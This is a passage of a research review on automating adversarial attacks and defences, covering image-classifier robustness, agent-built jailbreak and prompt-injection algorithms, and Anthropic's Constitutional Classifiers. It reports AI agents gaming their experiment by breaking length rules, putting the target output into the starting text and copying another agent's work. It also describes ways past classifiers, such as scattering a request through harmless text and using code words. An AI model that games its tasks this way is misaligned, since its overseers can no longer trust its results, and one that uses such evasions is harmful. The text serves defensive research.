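In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) blamed many inflated robustness figures on badly tuned attacks. They built AutoAttack, a package of four attacks that runs on an image classifier without manual tuning.

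A person normally has to choose the step size for PGD. Croce and Hein's version starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget and adjusts it during the attack. In a run of 100 steps, it checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far. The attack therefore explores widely at first and makes finer adjustments later.

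The usual loss causes a different problem when a network is very confident. Suppose a network gives three classes the scores 3, 2 and 1, which it converts into a 67% probability for the first class. Multiplying all its scores by 100 never changes its answer, but it brings the probability so close to 100% that the computer rounds it to 100%, and the gradient practically vanishes. Croce and Hein's alternative divides the gap between the first and second scores by the gap between the first and third. This gives (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 0.5 before the multiplication and (300 − 200)/(300 − 100) = 0.5 after it. One CIFAR-10 defence had 89% accuracy when the attack used the usual loss and 0% when it used the new one.

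AutoAttack runs four attacks. Two are the improved PGD, one with each loss. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the answer, and the fourth ignores gradients and tries random changes. An image counts as misclassified if any of the four succeeds. The variety is useful because most of the four do badly against at least one defence. In one case, the random attack was 70 points worse than the best of the four.

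Croce and Hein ran the package on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Accuracy was lower than the designers had reported for 48 of the 49 classifiers that didn't use randomness, and over 10 percentage points lower for more than ten of them. For the remaining one, the two figures differed by only 0.03 points, and the designers had restarted PGD 180 times to get theirs. This was strong evidence that a program could do much of the routine work of testing.

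AutoAttack was much less reliable on unusual defences. It cut the accuracy of an adversarially trained k-Winners-Take-All network from the reported 52.4% to 18.5%, enough to refute the original claim, but an attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed by hand had cut such a network's accuracy to almost zero. AutoAttack also missed most of the weakness of the "ensemble everything everywhere" defence.

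A fixed set of attacks such as AutoAttack is not tailored to the defence it tests. If the defence includes a detector, AutoAttack is designed only to change the classifier's label, not to evade the detector. If the defence rounds its inputs, someone has to add BPDA first. Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

### Searching for an attack that fits the defence

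Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, tried to automate the tailoring as well. They collected the techniques that experts had used in earlier adaptive attacks and wrote a program to search for the best combination. Their tool, Adaptive AutoAttack, can choose among eight attack algorithms, their settings and a range of losses. It can also attack a simplified copy of the network, with a layer removed or with BPDA in place of a step that has no useful gradient. It works as follows:

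1. Run a standard attack on many simplified copies of the network, and keep the copy whose adversarial examples work best on the real one.
2. Try 64 combinations of algorithm, settings and loss on 100 images. Test the best 16 on 200 images and the best 4 on 400, then keep the winner.
3. Set aside the images on which the winner succeeded, and search for a second attack on the remaining images, then a third.

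The second step runs 64 × 100 + 16 × 200 + 4 × 400 = 11,200 attacks on single images. Running all 64 combinations on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take 640,000 attacks.

Yao and colleagues tested the tool on 24 defences. For ten of them, it found adversarial examples for an additional 3.0% to 50.8% of images, compared with AutoAttack. For the other 14, its attacks were about as strong as AutoAttack's and typically twice as fast. The table compares the accuracy of defences under both programs' attacks with their accuracy under the best attack people had designed for each one.

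| Defence | AutoAttack | Adaptive AutoAttack | Attack designed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 2020 classifier with a detector | 77.6% | 26.9% | 31.6% |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 5.4% | 2.3% | 0.16% |
| A detector that checks confidence and the effect of noise | 6.3% | 3.1% | 0% |

In the first row, the program beat the defence designers' own adaptive attack, although its search space did not include the main technique they had used. This is a direct counterexample to the 2020 claim. The experts did slightly better than the program in the other two rows. Yao and colleagues had also made the k-Winners-Take-All test harder by removing the algorithm that Tramèr and colleagues had used.

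The program defeated the detector in the last row by choosing a weak attack. Stronger attacks made the network so confident in the wrong answer that the detector flagged them. A person might easily have ruled out a weak attack in advance.

The program can also save people from guessing how to simplify a defence. For thermometer encoding, it tried three substitutes for the encoding step. The attack using the simplest substitute, which leaves the image unchanged, reduced accuracy to 18.5%, while the attack using a small trained network reduced it to 3.7%.

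Some of the largest gains required extra computation. On another k-Winners-Take-All network, AutoAttack left 64.9% accuracy, and Adaptive AutoAttack left 63.6% with its normal time limit. When Yao and colleagues allowed each attack 30 seconds per image, accuracy fell to 17.7%, but the final attack took 38 hours to run. A user who stopped at the normal limit would not have known the defence was so weak. The 26.9% in the table also came from a longer search, with eight attacks in sequence. With the usual three, the program left 39.5%, a slightly weaker result than that of the designers' own attack.

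The tool found almost nothing new on five of the best adversarially trained networks, lowering accuracy by at most 0.08 points. Those networks may be about as robust as AutoAttack suggests. But every attack the tool found for them was a variation on the same algorithm, so the tool might have lacked the right technique. Yao and colleagues expected people to keep inventing new kinds of attack, which they thought fully automated methods could not yet do.

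*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2023) introduces AutoAE, which automates the choice of attacks in a package like AutoAttack. It keeps adding whichever attack breaks the most additional images per extra round of computation. Packages built on two older networks lowered the best known accuracy estimate for 29 of 45 leading defences. For 22 of them, the drop was less than a tenth of a percentage point, which again suggests that AutoAttack is fairly accurate for ordinary adversarial training.

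Liu and colleagues also report that a package built for the top-ranked defence cut that defence's accuracy from 66.5% to 46.3%. That would be a very large effect, and it is hard to reconcile with the tiny gains that Yao and colleagues got from tailoring attacks to similar networks, so the result needs confirmation before anyone relies on it.

### Agents against research code

Search programs can only use techniques that somebody has built into them. A language-model agent can read a defence's code and write its own attack, which is much closer to what Tramèr and colleagues did by hand. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests this ability on 75 defences for image classifiers.

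Of the benchmark's 75 defences, 24 come from a self-study course whose teachers rewrote known defences to make them easy to analyse. The other 51 use code that researchers released with their papers or wrote to reproduce someone else's defence. To find them, the team filtered more than 600,000 papers down to 211 that presented suitably varied defences with public code. They could get the code from only 46 of these to work, and most of the rest still failed after a few hours of manual effort. People had already got the benchmark's code working, so it leaves out that tedious part of an expert's job.

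The agent gets the defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return altered versions of the images within the perturbation budget. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals. Existing general-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences, so the team built an agent that works through four tasks in order: run the defence, get gradients from it, try a single-step attack, and extend the attack to many steps.

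The table combines results from the first version of the paper, in March 2025, and the conference version that July.

| Attacker | Course exercises broken | Research code broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

Success on the exercises was a poor guide to success on real research code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many of the research defences. Between the two versions of the paper, the best single agent's result on research code rose from 21% to 30%, and combining several agents raised it to 37%.

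The first version also records where the agents got stuck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 research defences running in the required form and obtained gradients from 22. It carried out a successful single-step attack on 13 and a full attack on 11. Most of the failures therefore came before the attack itself. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, mainly because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version. Better programming skills alone would probably remove many of these failures.

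The agent also failed at times in the part of the work that Tramèr and colleagues thought needed an expert. Some defences gave the agent gradients that didn't lead towards adversarial examples, and it never found the right remedy. Even giving the models a paper that explained how to break the defence did not help much.

A score of 100% may not be possible. The team included at least one adversarially trained network, and some of these networks are robust enough to pass the test against any known attack. For example, the network of Mądry and colleagues has an ordinary accuracy of 87.1% and keeps just over half of that, 44.0%, under AutoAttack. So a human expert would not have broken all of the 63% of research defences that the ensemble failed to break. Carlini and colleagues don't give a human score for comparison.

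These results are also old. The project's public *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses* stop at Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Opus 4 appears to be the newest model with a published score. Agents have become much better at programming since then, so 37% is probably far below what they could achieve in late 2026.

### Agents that improve the attack algorithm

In *Claudini*, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) asked newer agents to improve the algorithms that search for jailbreaks and prompt injections, rather than to break one defence after another. These algorithms descend from GCG and look for a short string of text that pushes a model towards a chosen output. They need full access to the model, so nobody can run them directly against a commercial model whose parameters are secret.

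In most experiments the agent was Claude Opus 4.6, which started with a library of 33 published algorithms and their results. About 100 times, it read the earlier results, wrote a new algorithm, ran it with a fixed amount of computation and used the loss to decide what to try next. The loss measures how far the target model was from producing the chosen output.

The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that judges whether a message breaks a safety policy. The agent developed its algorithms on one harmful request, and the researchers then tested them on 40 others. The best published algorithm got 48% of these requests past the safeguard, while the best algorithms from two separate runs of the agent got 75% and 80% past it.

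With only 40 requests, 80% means 32 successes and 48% means 19. The gap is too large to plausibly be due to chance. But the researchers used the same 40 requests to pick the best of each run's many versions, so the exact figure is probably a little too high.

In the second test, the agent never saw the defence. It developed algorithms that made three small, undefended models produce random strings of ten tokens. Random strings have no meaning to exploit, so only a better search could improve the score. The researchers then used the algorithms for prompt injection against the large version of MetaSecAlign, which Nasr and colleagues had already broken in a different test. The best algorithms succeeded on all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best published algorithm after tuning.

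An attack succeeded in this test if it got the model to write the single word "Hacked", which is easier than getting an agent to complete a harmful task. MetaSecAlign still did badly, because the attack worked every time without being adapted to it. Since no one had adapted the attack, the result is not evidence that agents can adapt attacks to a defence. The test on OpenAI's safeguard is better evidence of that, because the agent developed those algorithms against the safeguard itself.

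### The comparison with ordinary tuning

Panfilov and colleagues tested whether the agent had only found better settings for the old algorithms. They used Optuna, a standard program for hyperparameter search, to run 100 trials on each of the 25 best published algorithms. The table shows the loss on the five random strings used for development and on new ones. A lower loss is better for the attacker.

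| Method | Loss on development strings | Loss on new strings |
|---|---|---|
| Best published algorithm | 3.78 | 4.02 |
| The same algorithm, tuned by Optuna | 1.70 | 2.45 |
| Agent's best algorithm | 0.12 | 0.26 |

Optuna overfitted to the five development strings. As the search continued, the loss on those strings kept falling while the loss on new strings stopped improving. Optuna can change only the numbers in an algorithm, while the agent could also change the algorithm's structure, and its structural improvements carried over to new strings.

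The comparison was not entirely fair. The researchers moved the agent to a different target model whenever progress stalled, so it worked on three models, while Optuna worked on only one. Using several models tends to reduce overfitting. But the agent had already beaten Optuna's best result by its sixth experiment, before the first change of model, so the changes can't explain the whole difference.

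The agent also did a lot of ordinary tuning. Most of its versions changed only the settings of an earlier version, and its best algorithm came from a family with 46 such variants. The structural improvements mostly combined parts of published algorithms. Panfilov and colleagues found few original ideas, and most of those were ways to get a stalled search moving again. They suspect their set-up limited the agents, because it made them run a complete attack to test each idea, whereas a person could check smaller ideas along the way.

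The agents did much worse without the library. When Claude Opus 4.6 started from GCG alone, with internet access, its loss on the development strings rose from 0.12 to 2.12, which is worse than Optuna's result with the published algorithms. GPT-5.5's loss rose from 1.06 to 6.03. So the agents depended on years of human research, although human researchers also build on earlier work.

People still had to watch for cheating. In one run, after Claude ran out of real improvements, it began using longer strings than the rules allowed and searching for lucky random numbers. This lowered the development loss but didn't help on new requests. GPT-5.5 found that it could lower the loss by putting the desired output into the starting text, and the researchers told it not to. In another run, it copied from a Claude agent working on the same machines, so the researchers stopped the run and went back to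 an earlier point.

Testing on new requests automatically exposed some of this cheating, but not GPT-5.5's shortcut, which had the lowest loss on new strings, at 0.04. The shortcut did poorly only when the researchers tried it on a real defence.

### How much of the 2020 claim is left

Some adaptive attacks have been automated, so the claim that they cannot be is not literally true. Adaptive AutoAttack tailored its attacks to each defence and attacked one defence more successfully than its own designers had. Language-model agents have since broken defences by reading their code and writing attacks for it. Ma and colleagues also used an automatic adaptive attacker to test ten defences against prompt injection. On one agent, five of the ten had almost completely stopped the fixed attacks, but the automatic attacker got past four of those five.

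The warning behind the claim is still sound, because a defence that survives an automated attack may have a weakness that an expert would find. In 2025, people also outperformed an automated search against language-model defences, at least as a large group. Using several different attackers may help. Jain and colleagues found that three attacking models together discovered 1.7 to 2.2 times as many different successful attacks as the best one alone. However, the three had three times as many attempts, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from variety.

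Panfilov and colleagues argue that every new defence should at least have to withstand attacks developed by agents. This seems reasonable, since designers have often tested their own defences badly and an agent has no stake in the result. But an agent can fail for reasons unrelated to the defence, such as an outdated software library. A failed automated attack is therefore little evidence that a defence works unless the same agent can break a similar defence that is known to be weak.

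Whether a program can tune a defence without an expert depends largely on whether the defence is of a familiar kind. With ordinary adversarial training, AutoAttack and more elaborate programs usually agree on robustness to within a tenth of a point, while changing the weight decay can make a difference of almost six points, so a program can probably compare such settings on its own. With detectors and defences that mask gradients, automated attacks have overestimated robustness by as much as 50 points. A program free to invent its own defences would be rewarded for finding designs whose robustness is overestimated in this way, so a person would still need to check them.

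## Experiments in automating the defence

In adversarial training, a program generates the training attacks, but people decide how strong those attacks are, how much weight decay to use, how to balance ordinary images against attacked ones, and what kind of network to train. Researchers have tried to automate each of these decisions. For language models, some have built automated loops that find attacks and use them to repair the defence. The evidence for most of these systems comes from their designers' own tests.

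### Learning the training attack

Ordinary adversarial training uses the same attack throughout. On CIFAR-10 this is typically PGD with a budget of 8/255, ten rounds and a step size of 2/255. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *LAS-AT*, trained a second network, the strategy network, to choose these three numbers separately for each image. Training works as follows:

1. The strategy network takes an image and gives a probability to each available budget, step size and number of rounds.
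2. The program draws one value of each according to these probabilities and runs PGD with them against the classifier.
3. The classifier trains on the altered image, as in ordinary adversarial training.
4. The program scores the attack and adjusts the strategy network so that high-scoring choices become more likely.

The score is

$$L(w,x_a)-\alpha\,L(\hat w,x_r)-\beta\,L(\hat w,x)$$

where L is the loss, w stands for the classifier's current weights and x_a for the altered image. The weights ŵ are what the classifier would have after one training step on x_a. The other two images are x, the original, and x_r, a version altered by a fixed reference attack. A good training attack therefore fools the current classifier, and training on it helps the classifier with both the reference attack and ordinary images.

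Jia and colleagues set α to 2 and β to 4. Suppose one attack causes a loss of 2.0, and a training step on it leaves losses of 1.0 on the reference attack and 0.3 on the original image. Its score is 2.0 − 2.0 − 1.2 = −1.2. A stronger attack causes a loss of 2.4 but leaves losses of 1.2 and 0.5, so it scores 2.4 − 2.4 − 2.0 = −2.0. The strategy network learns to choose the weaker attack because training on it improves the classifier more.

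The strategy network chose budgets from its whole range early in training and mostly large ones later. It thus learned a schedule similar to those other researchers had already programmed by hand, which went from weak attacks to strong ones.

This method replaces three hand-set numbers with at least ten others. People now set both ends of a range for the budget (3 to 15), the step size (1 to 6) and the number of rounds (3 to 15). They also set α, β, the strategy network's learning rate, and a number k that controls how often the strategy network trains relative to the classifier. The three original numbers also remain in the reference attack.

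Jia and colleagues give one set of values for all three of their datasets, and more settings needn't mean more work if the same values suit every dataset. But the gain over ordinary adversarial training depended noticeably on k, ranging from 0.4 to 1.1 points across the five values they tried on a small CIFAR-10 network. They picked the best value by its accuracy on the test images, which probably makes the gain look slightly too large.

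### Learned attacks against well-tuned baselines

*A²* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) builds the training attack in ten steps. At each step, the program picks one of seven moves, such as following the gradient, adding random noise or doing nothing, and blends five step sizes. This allows about 282 million sequences of moves, and the program learns which choices raise the loss most for a given image. *A²* added about 5% to training time in one test, while LAS-AT added 40% in another.

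The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for CIFAR-10 networks of the same design. AWP is a form of adversarial training that perturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs.

| Training method | LAS-AT tests: fixed attack | LAS-AT tests: learned attack | A² tests: fixed attack | A² tests: learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 51.7% | 53.6% | 47.0% | 48.4% |
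| TRADES | 53.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 55.0% |
| AWP | 53.9% | 55.5% | 54.0% | 54.9% |

The learned attack helped in all six comparisons, by up to two points. These gains are probably real, because the trained classifier is an ordinary network with nothing added to it, and AutoAttack has proved fairly accurate for such networks.

Ordinary adversarial training scored 51.7% with a fixed attack and early stopping in the LAS-AT tests, compared with 48.4% with a learned attack in the A² tests. The two set-ups may differ in other ways, but stopping at the right time seems to help more than learning the attack. A² also still needed early stopping. On SVHN, its robust accuracy under PGD peaked at 56.8% and had fallen to 44.8% by the end of training.

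The gain was also smaller on an already highly tuned network. For the leading CIFAR-10 network trained without extra data, LAS-AT raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 57.2% to 57.6%.

Jia and colleagues also report that their method reached 55.6% accuracy under PGD, compared with 49.9% for the best hand-made schedule of attacks. But early-stopped adversarial training with a fixed attack reached 55.1% in their own tests, so the hand-made schedule was a weak baseline.

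A² has its own settings, including a learning rate and the list of moves, but they seem to need little tuning. Changing the learning rate by a factor of ten in either direction altered the attack's effect by less than 0.3 points.

### Settings that adjust during training

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022), in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, automated weight decay, the setting that mattered so much in the experiments by Pang and colleagues. The loss pushes a network's weights towards better answers while weight decay pulls them towards zero, and with a fixed value the balance between these two forces shifts as training goes on. Ghiasi and colleagues keep the balance constant by recalculating the weight decay at every step:

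$$\lambda_t=\rho\,\frac{\|g_t\|}{\|w_t\|}$$

Here ‖g_t‖ is the size of the gradient of the loss, ‖w_t‖ is the size of the weights, and ρ is the ratio of the pull towards zero to the push from the loss. With ρ = 0.022, the pull is always 2.2% as strong as the push. If the weights have size 10 and the gradient has size 0.5, weight decay is 0.0011. When the gradient shrinks to 0.1, weight decay falls to 0.00022.

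A person still has to choose ρ. The table compares the best ratio with the best fixed value for six datasets and gives accuracy under AutoAttack for each.

| Dataset | Best fixed weight decay | Best ratio ρ | Accuracy with fixed value | Accuracy with ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.00089 | 0.022 | 45.2% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.0005 | 0.022 | 22.5% | 27.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.0021 | 0.017 | 16.7% | 19.7% |
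| SVHN | 0.0000005 | 0.024 | 44.2% | 47.1% |
| FashionMNIST | 0.00089 | 0.014 | 78.7% | 79.2% |
| Flowers | 0.005 | 0.067 | 32.4% | 39.2% |

The best fixed values differ by a factor of 10,000, or a factor of 10 without SVHN, while the best ratios differ by a factor of less than five. Someone with a new dataset therefore has a much narrower range to search with ratios, which makes this one of the more convincing attempts to reduce hand-tuning. Ghiasi and colleagues tried up to twice as many fixed values as ratios, which gave the older method a fair chance in that respect.

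The improvement in robustness is less certain. In a different set-up, Pang and colleagues reached 52.2% on CIFAR-10 with a fixed weight decay of 0.0005. Some of the five-point gain might disappear if the baseline had a better network or learning-rate schedule.

*Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Waseda, Chang and Echizen, 2024) uses another rule to set the balance between attacked and ordinary images. The weight on attacked images equals the network's accuracy on ordinary training images in the previous epoch. If that accuracy was 80%, attacked images get a weight of 0.8 and ordinary ones get 0.2. Training therefore gives more weight to attacked images once the network has learned to classify ordinary ones.

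They compared this rule with five hand-chosen pairs of weights on CIFAR-10. On a small network, the rule gave 52.1% accuracy under PGD, while the hand-chosen pairs gave between 46.7% and 52.3%. On a larger network, it gave 52.7%, compared with 50.4% for the best hand-chosen pair. The rule therefore avoided a search for weights with almost no loss of robustness, though it was compared with only five pairs.

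Other settings of the same defence still had to be chosen by hand. Waseda and colleagues set the strength of another term in the loss to 30 for the small network and 100 for the large one. They also chose which layers that term applies to, and say the right choice is unclear for new kinds of network. A rule based on training accuracy also cannot account for how often attacks will occur.

### Reusing settings from another dataset

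A simpler way to save work is to tune a defence once and reuse the settings. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Generalist++*, with a defence that trains several copies of a network on different tasks, such as ordinary images, attacks with a limit on the change to each pixel, and attacks with a limit on the Euclidean distance from the original image. The program averages the copies' weights into one network and, later in training, regularly copies the average back to all of them. The main new settings are how to weight the copies in the average and how often to copy it back.

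Wang and colleagues chose these settings on CIFAR-10 and reused them on CIFAR-100. The version trained on both kinds of attack kept 27.3% accuracy against pixel-limited attacks and 39.5% against Euclidean ones, compared with 25.7% and 32.8% for the other method they tested with the best average. The reused settings helped less on ImageNet, where a version trained on ordinary images and pixel-limited attacks raised robust accuracy from 35.0% to 35.9% and ordinary accuracy from 64.0% to 65.5%.

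Most other settings did not carry over. For ImageNet, Wang and colleagues changed the weight decay, doubled the number of epochs and cut the training attack from ten rounds to three. Even on CIFAR-10, they used five times as much weight decay for the small network as for the large one.

Some of their comparisons also make the method look better than it is. They ran TRADES only with β = 1, which favours ordinary accuracy over robustness. Their "union" robustness is the average of the accuracies under the two kinds of attack, but an attacker who can use either kind will pick whichever works. One CIFAR-10 network has a union score of 60.7%, but its accuracy against such an attacker is at most 53.3%, which is its accuracy against pixel-limited attacks alone.

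### Searching for a robust network design

Programs can also choose the structure of a network, such as which layers it has and how they connect. Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues, in *On Adversarial Robustness*, compared designs found by such programs with well-known designs made by people. They left out adversarial training to isolate the effect of the structure. The table shows the highest accuracy under attack among the designs of each type.

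| Dataset | Designed by | One-step attack | PGD with 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | People | 53.5% | 26.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Programs | 66.1% | 11.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | People | 22.9% | 7.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Programs | 34.9% | 3.1% |

In a study by Devaguptapu and colleagues, networks designed by people were more robust against PGD than networks designed by programs on all four datasets, including ImageNet. Devaguptapu and colleagues conclude that programs' designs are more robust on small, simple tasks and people's designs on larger or harder ones, but their results support the claim about small tasks only for weak attacks. A search that scored designs with the one-step attack would have picked the wrong type of network for CIFAR-10.

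Even the PGD results look doubtful. The undefended network kept 26.2% accuracy, whereas several other teams have found that ordinary CIFAR-10 networks have 0% accuracy under a proper attack with the same budget. This suggests that ten rounds were too few or that the attack relied on misleading gradients. A stronger attack might change the ranking.

The programs had searched for designs with high ordinary accuracy, so the study also doesn't test searching for robustness. Devaguptapu and colleagues describe two earlier attempts that did include attacks. One team adversarially trained the whole collection of possible designs before searching it, which makes it hard to tell how much the design contributed. The other scored designs on a fixed set of adversarial examples made in advance. This static evaluation would reward designs that happen to resist those particular examples.

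### Training an attacker and a defender together

Developers of language models usually look for attacks on a finished model and then retrain it. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) combines the two stages in a system called Self-RedTeam, in which a single model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a simple request, which may be harmful or harmless, to make it harder to judge, and the defender answers the rewritten request. A separate judge model then labels the request and the answer, and reinforcement learning rewards whichever side did better.

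The defender loses points for harmful answers and also for refusing harmless requests. Without the second penalty, the easiest way to win would be to refuse everything. Liu and colleagues tested another training method, LLM-LAT, which almost eliminated harmful answers from a Llama model but also reduced the share of harmless requests it answered from 92.4% to 0.4%.

They also proved that the defender would be safe if training reached a Nash equilibrium, a point where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. The proof assumes that a refusal scores zero and a harmful answer scores less. Suppose some prompt still produced a harmful answer at equilibrium. The attacker could push the defender's average score below zero by sending that prompt every time, so the average at equilibrium must already be below zero. But the defender could raise it to zero by refusing everything,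 which contradicts the assumption that neither side can improve.

The theorem describes where training would ideally end, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach. "Safe" also means only that the judge gives the answer a score of at least zero. In practice, the attacker is a language model of limited ability, and it may stop finding new attacks while many remain.

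Liu and colleagues tested the trained models against three attack methods from other researchers. X-Teaming plans an attack over several turns of a conversation, PAIR repeatedly rewrites a single prompt, and AutoDAN uses an optimisation algorithm. The table shows attack success rates before and after self-play.

| Model | X-Teaming | PAIR | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 88% → 62% | 30% → 15% | 52% → 45% |
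| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 88% → 80% | 31% → 19% | 56% → 34% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 76% → 66% | 22% → 11% | 17% → 11% |

Self-play gave some protection against attackers the models had not trained with, but X-Teaming still succeeded in most cases. A likely reason is that the attacker in training generated only single prompts, so the defender was not trained against attacks spread over a conversation. Nobody had adapted these three methods to Self-RedTeam, and an attack designed for it might do better.

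The main weakness of automated defence loops is that they improve the defence against the attacks that their own attacker finds. When that attacker stops succeeding, the loop's results don't show whether the defence is strong or the attacker is weak. Weak attackers also made some image networks, and later Gemini 4 Argon, look more robust than they were.

Self-play, in which the attacker and defender both learn, makes the attacks more varied. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a defender that never changed, 86% of its attacks ended up using the same tactic. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. The defender also improved on a set of disguised harmful requests, where the largest model's rate of harmful answers fell from 74% to 51% when it trained on fixed attacks and to 37% with self-play. On a set of well-known jailbreak prompts, the two kinds of training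 did equally well.

People still supplied the judge, 26,000 starting requests, the sizes of the rewards and the instructions for each role. They also added ordinary fine-tuning, because self-play alone made the largest model much worse at conversation. The model's score on a standard comparison with GPT-4o fell from 37% to 21%, and the fine-tuning raised it to 38%. Replacing the judge with a newer one improved 8 of 11 safety measures on the one model tested.

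### Repairing a filter quickly

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, accept that attackers will keep finding jailbreaks and try to shorten how long each one works. In their best method, a language model takes one successful example of a jailbreak strategy and makes 1,000 attempts to write similar prompts for other harmful requests. A program then retrains a filter on these prompts and harmless ones, and sets the filter's threshold so that it refuses about as many harmless requests as before. Once someone has set up this process, each repair could run without a person.

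They tested the method with six jailbreak strategies on three language models. After the filter had seen one example of each strategy, the average attack success rate fell by a factor of more than 240. For variants it had not seen, such as requests in Morse code when the example used a different cipher, the rate fell by a factor of more than 15. At those rates, an attack that had worked 60% of the time would work less than 0.25% of the time in its original form and less than 4% as a new variant.

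Much of the improvement came from the automatically written prompts. When the filter was retrained on only the original examples, attacks succeeded 12% of the time across both kinds of test, compared with 1.3% when it was retrained with all the extra prompts as well. A simpler method, in which a language model wrote text patterns to block, also worked well on known attacks but much less well on new variants.

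Repairing a defence quickly can matter more than making it harder to break if each successful attack does little harm. Suppose attackers find a new jailbreak every ten days and everyone starts using it immediately. If each repair takes five days, the system is open to attack half the time. If each repair takes an hour, the system is open about 0.4% of the time, even though the defence breaks just as often. This is a good argument for investing in fast repair against ordinary misuse of a chatbot. The argument doesn't hold when one answer can cause a disaster, and Peng and colleagues say that rapid response alone may be inadequate in such cases.

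Their test was also easier than defending against real attackers. The researchers prepared the new variants in advance, so nobody searched for weaknesses in the repaired filter. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how the repairs work might design jailbreaks to exploit them.

A repair also can't begin until someone or something notices the attack. Peng and colleagues assume that a developer can recognise a jailbroken answer after sending it, and they used another language model to do this in their tests. But an attacker who uses a jailbreak rarely and tells nobody about it may go unnoticed for a long time, and the filter won't get the example it needs until the attack is noticed.

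## Evidence from defences in use

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are an unusually well-documented defence on a public chatbot. These safeguard classifiers are separate models that monitor conversations with Anthropic's Claude models and block harmful requests and answers. Anthropic has published details of two generations, including which parts of the work needed human decisions and which could be automated.

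### Writing the rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the first generation. Someone without scientific training who wanted to make a weapon would need reliable answers to many questions. The classifiers therefore target universal jailbreaks, strategies that work on most forbidden requests in a domain. A single harmful answer doesn't count as a failure under this threat model. Anthropic builds the classifiers as follows:

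1. People write a "constitution", a list in plain English of what to block and what to allow. For chemical weapons, it blocks help with acquiring restricted chemicals and allows explanations of high-school chemistry.
2. A language model with no training in refusal writes requests and answers for every category.
3. Programs translate and paraphrase these examples and combine them with known jailbreak techniques. Another program invents new attacks from descriptions of old ones.
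4. Two classifiers train on the results, together with harmless text from contractors. One checks the user's prompt. The other checks the answer as the chatbot writes it, and estimates after every token whether the complete answer will be harmful.
5. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

Programs write most of the classifiers' training data, but people supply the rules, the descriptions of known attacks and the threshold. The list of permitted topics matters as much as the list of forbidden ones, because without it the classifiers refuse too many harmless requests.

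### Paying people to break it

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the attackers spent about 4,700 hours on this (plausible range 3,200 to 7,400). Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. When the graders required about as much detail as that model would give, nobody got more than six answers.

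One report did seem to show a successful attack, which Sharma and colleagues traced to a programming error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. The classifier had worked, but a real attacker could have exploited the error just as well.

The prototype refused far more ordinary requests than later versions. Sharma and colleagues then trained smaller classifiers with new rules on chemical weapons. The new classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on Anthropic's public chatbot and used 23.7% more computation. In automated tests, a model protected by them refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers. But the 405 testers had attacked the stricter prototype, so nobody had shown that one system could both withstand thousands of hours of human attacks and refuse few ordinary requests.

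### Two gaps and a redesign

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two ways past the first design, which used separate classifiers for prompts and answers, each lacking information that the other had. Some attackers scattered the pieces of a harmful request through harmless material, so the prompt classifier did not detect the request. Others had the chatbot answer in code words, so the answer classifier did not detect anything dangerous.

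The redesign replaced them with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. A recipe that mentions food flavourings looks harmless on its own, but not if the prompt used those words as names for dangerous chemicals. The exchange classifier made attacks harder but took 50% more computation, because a larger model now had to check every answer.

Cunningham and colleagues then reduced the computation needed for screening. They first had a small classifier screen every exchange and send about 10% to a larger one. They then replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the chatbot has already computed while writing its answer. The probe adds almost no computation. It also uses the chatbot's internal state, which the impossibility proofs for external filters don't cover.

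The table compares the four designs. A serious break is a single strategy that got at least six of eight forbidden questions answered, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer.

| Design | Serious breaks | Queries by testers | Breaks per million queries | Computation, relative to the first design | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer checks | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100% | 0.073% |
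| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 150% | 0.038% |
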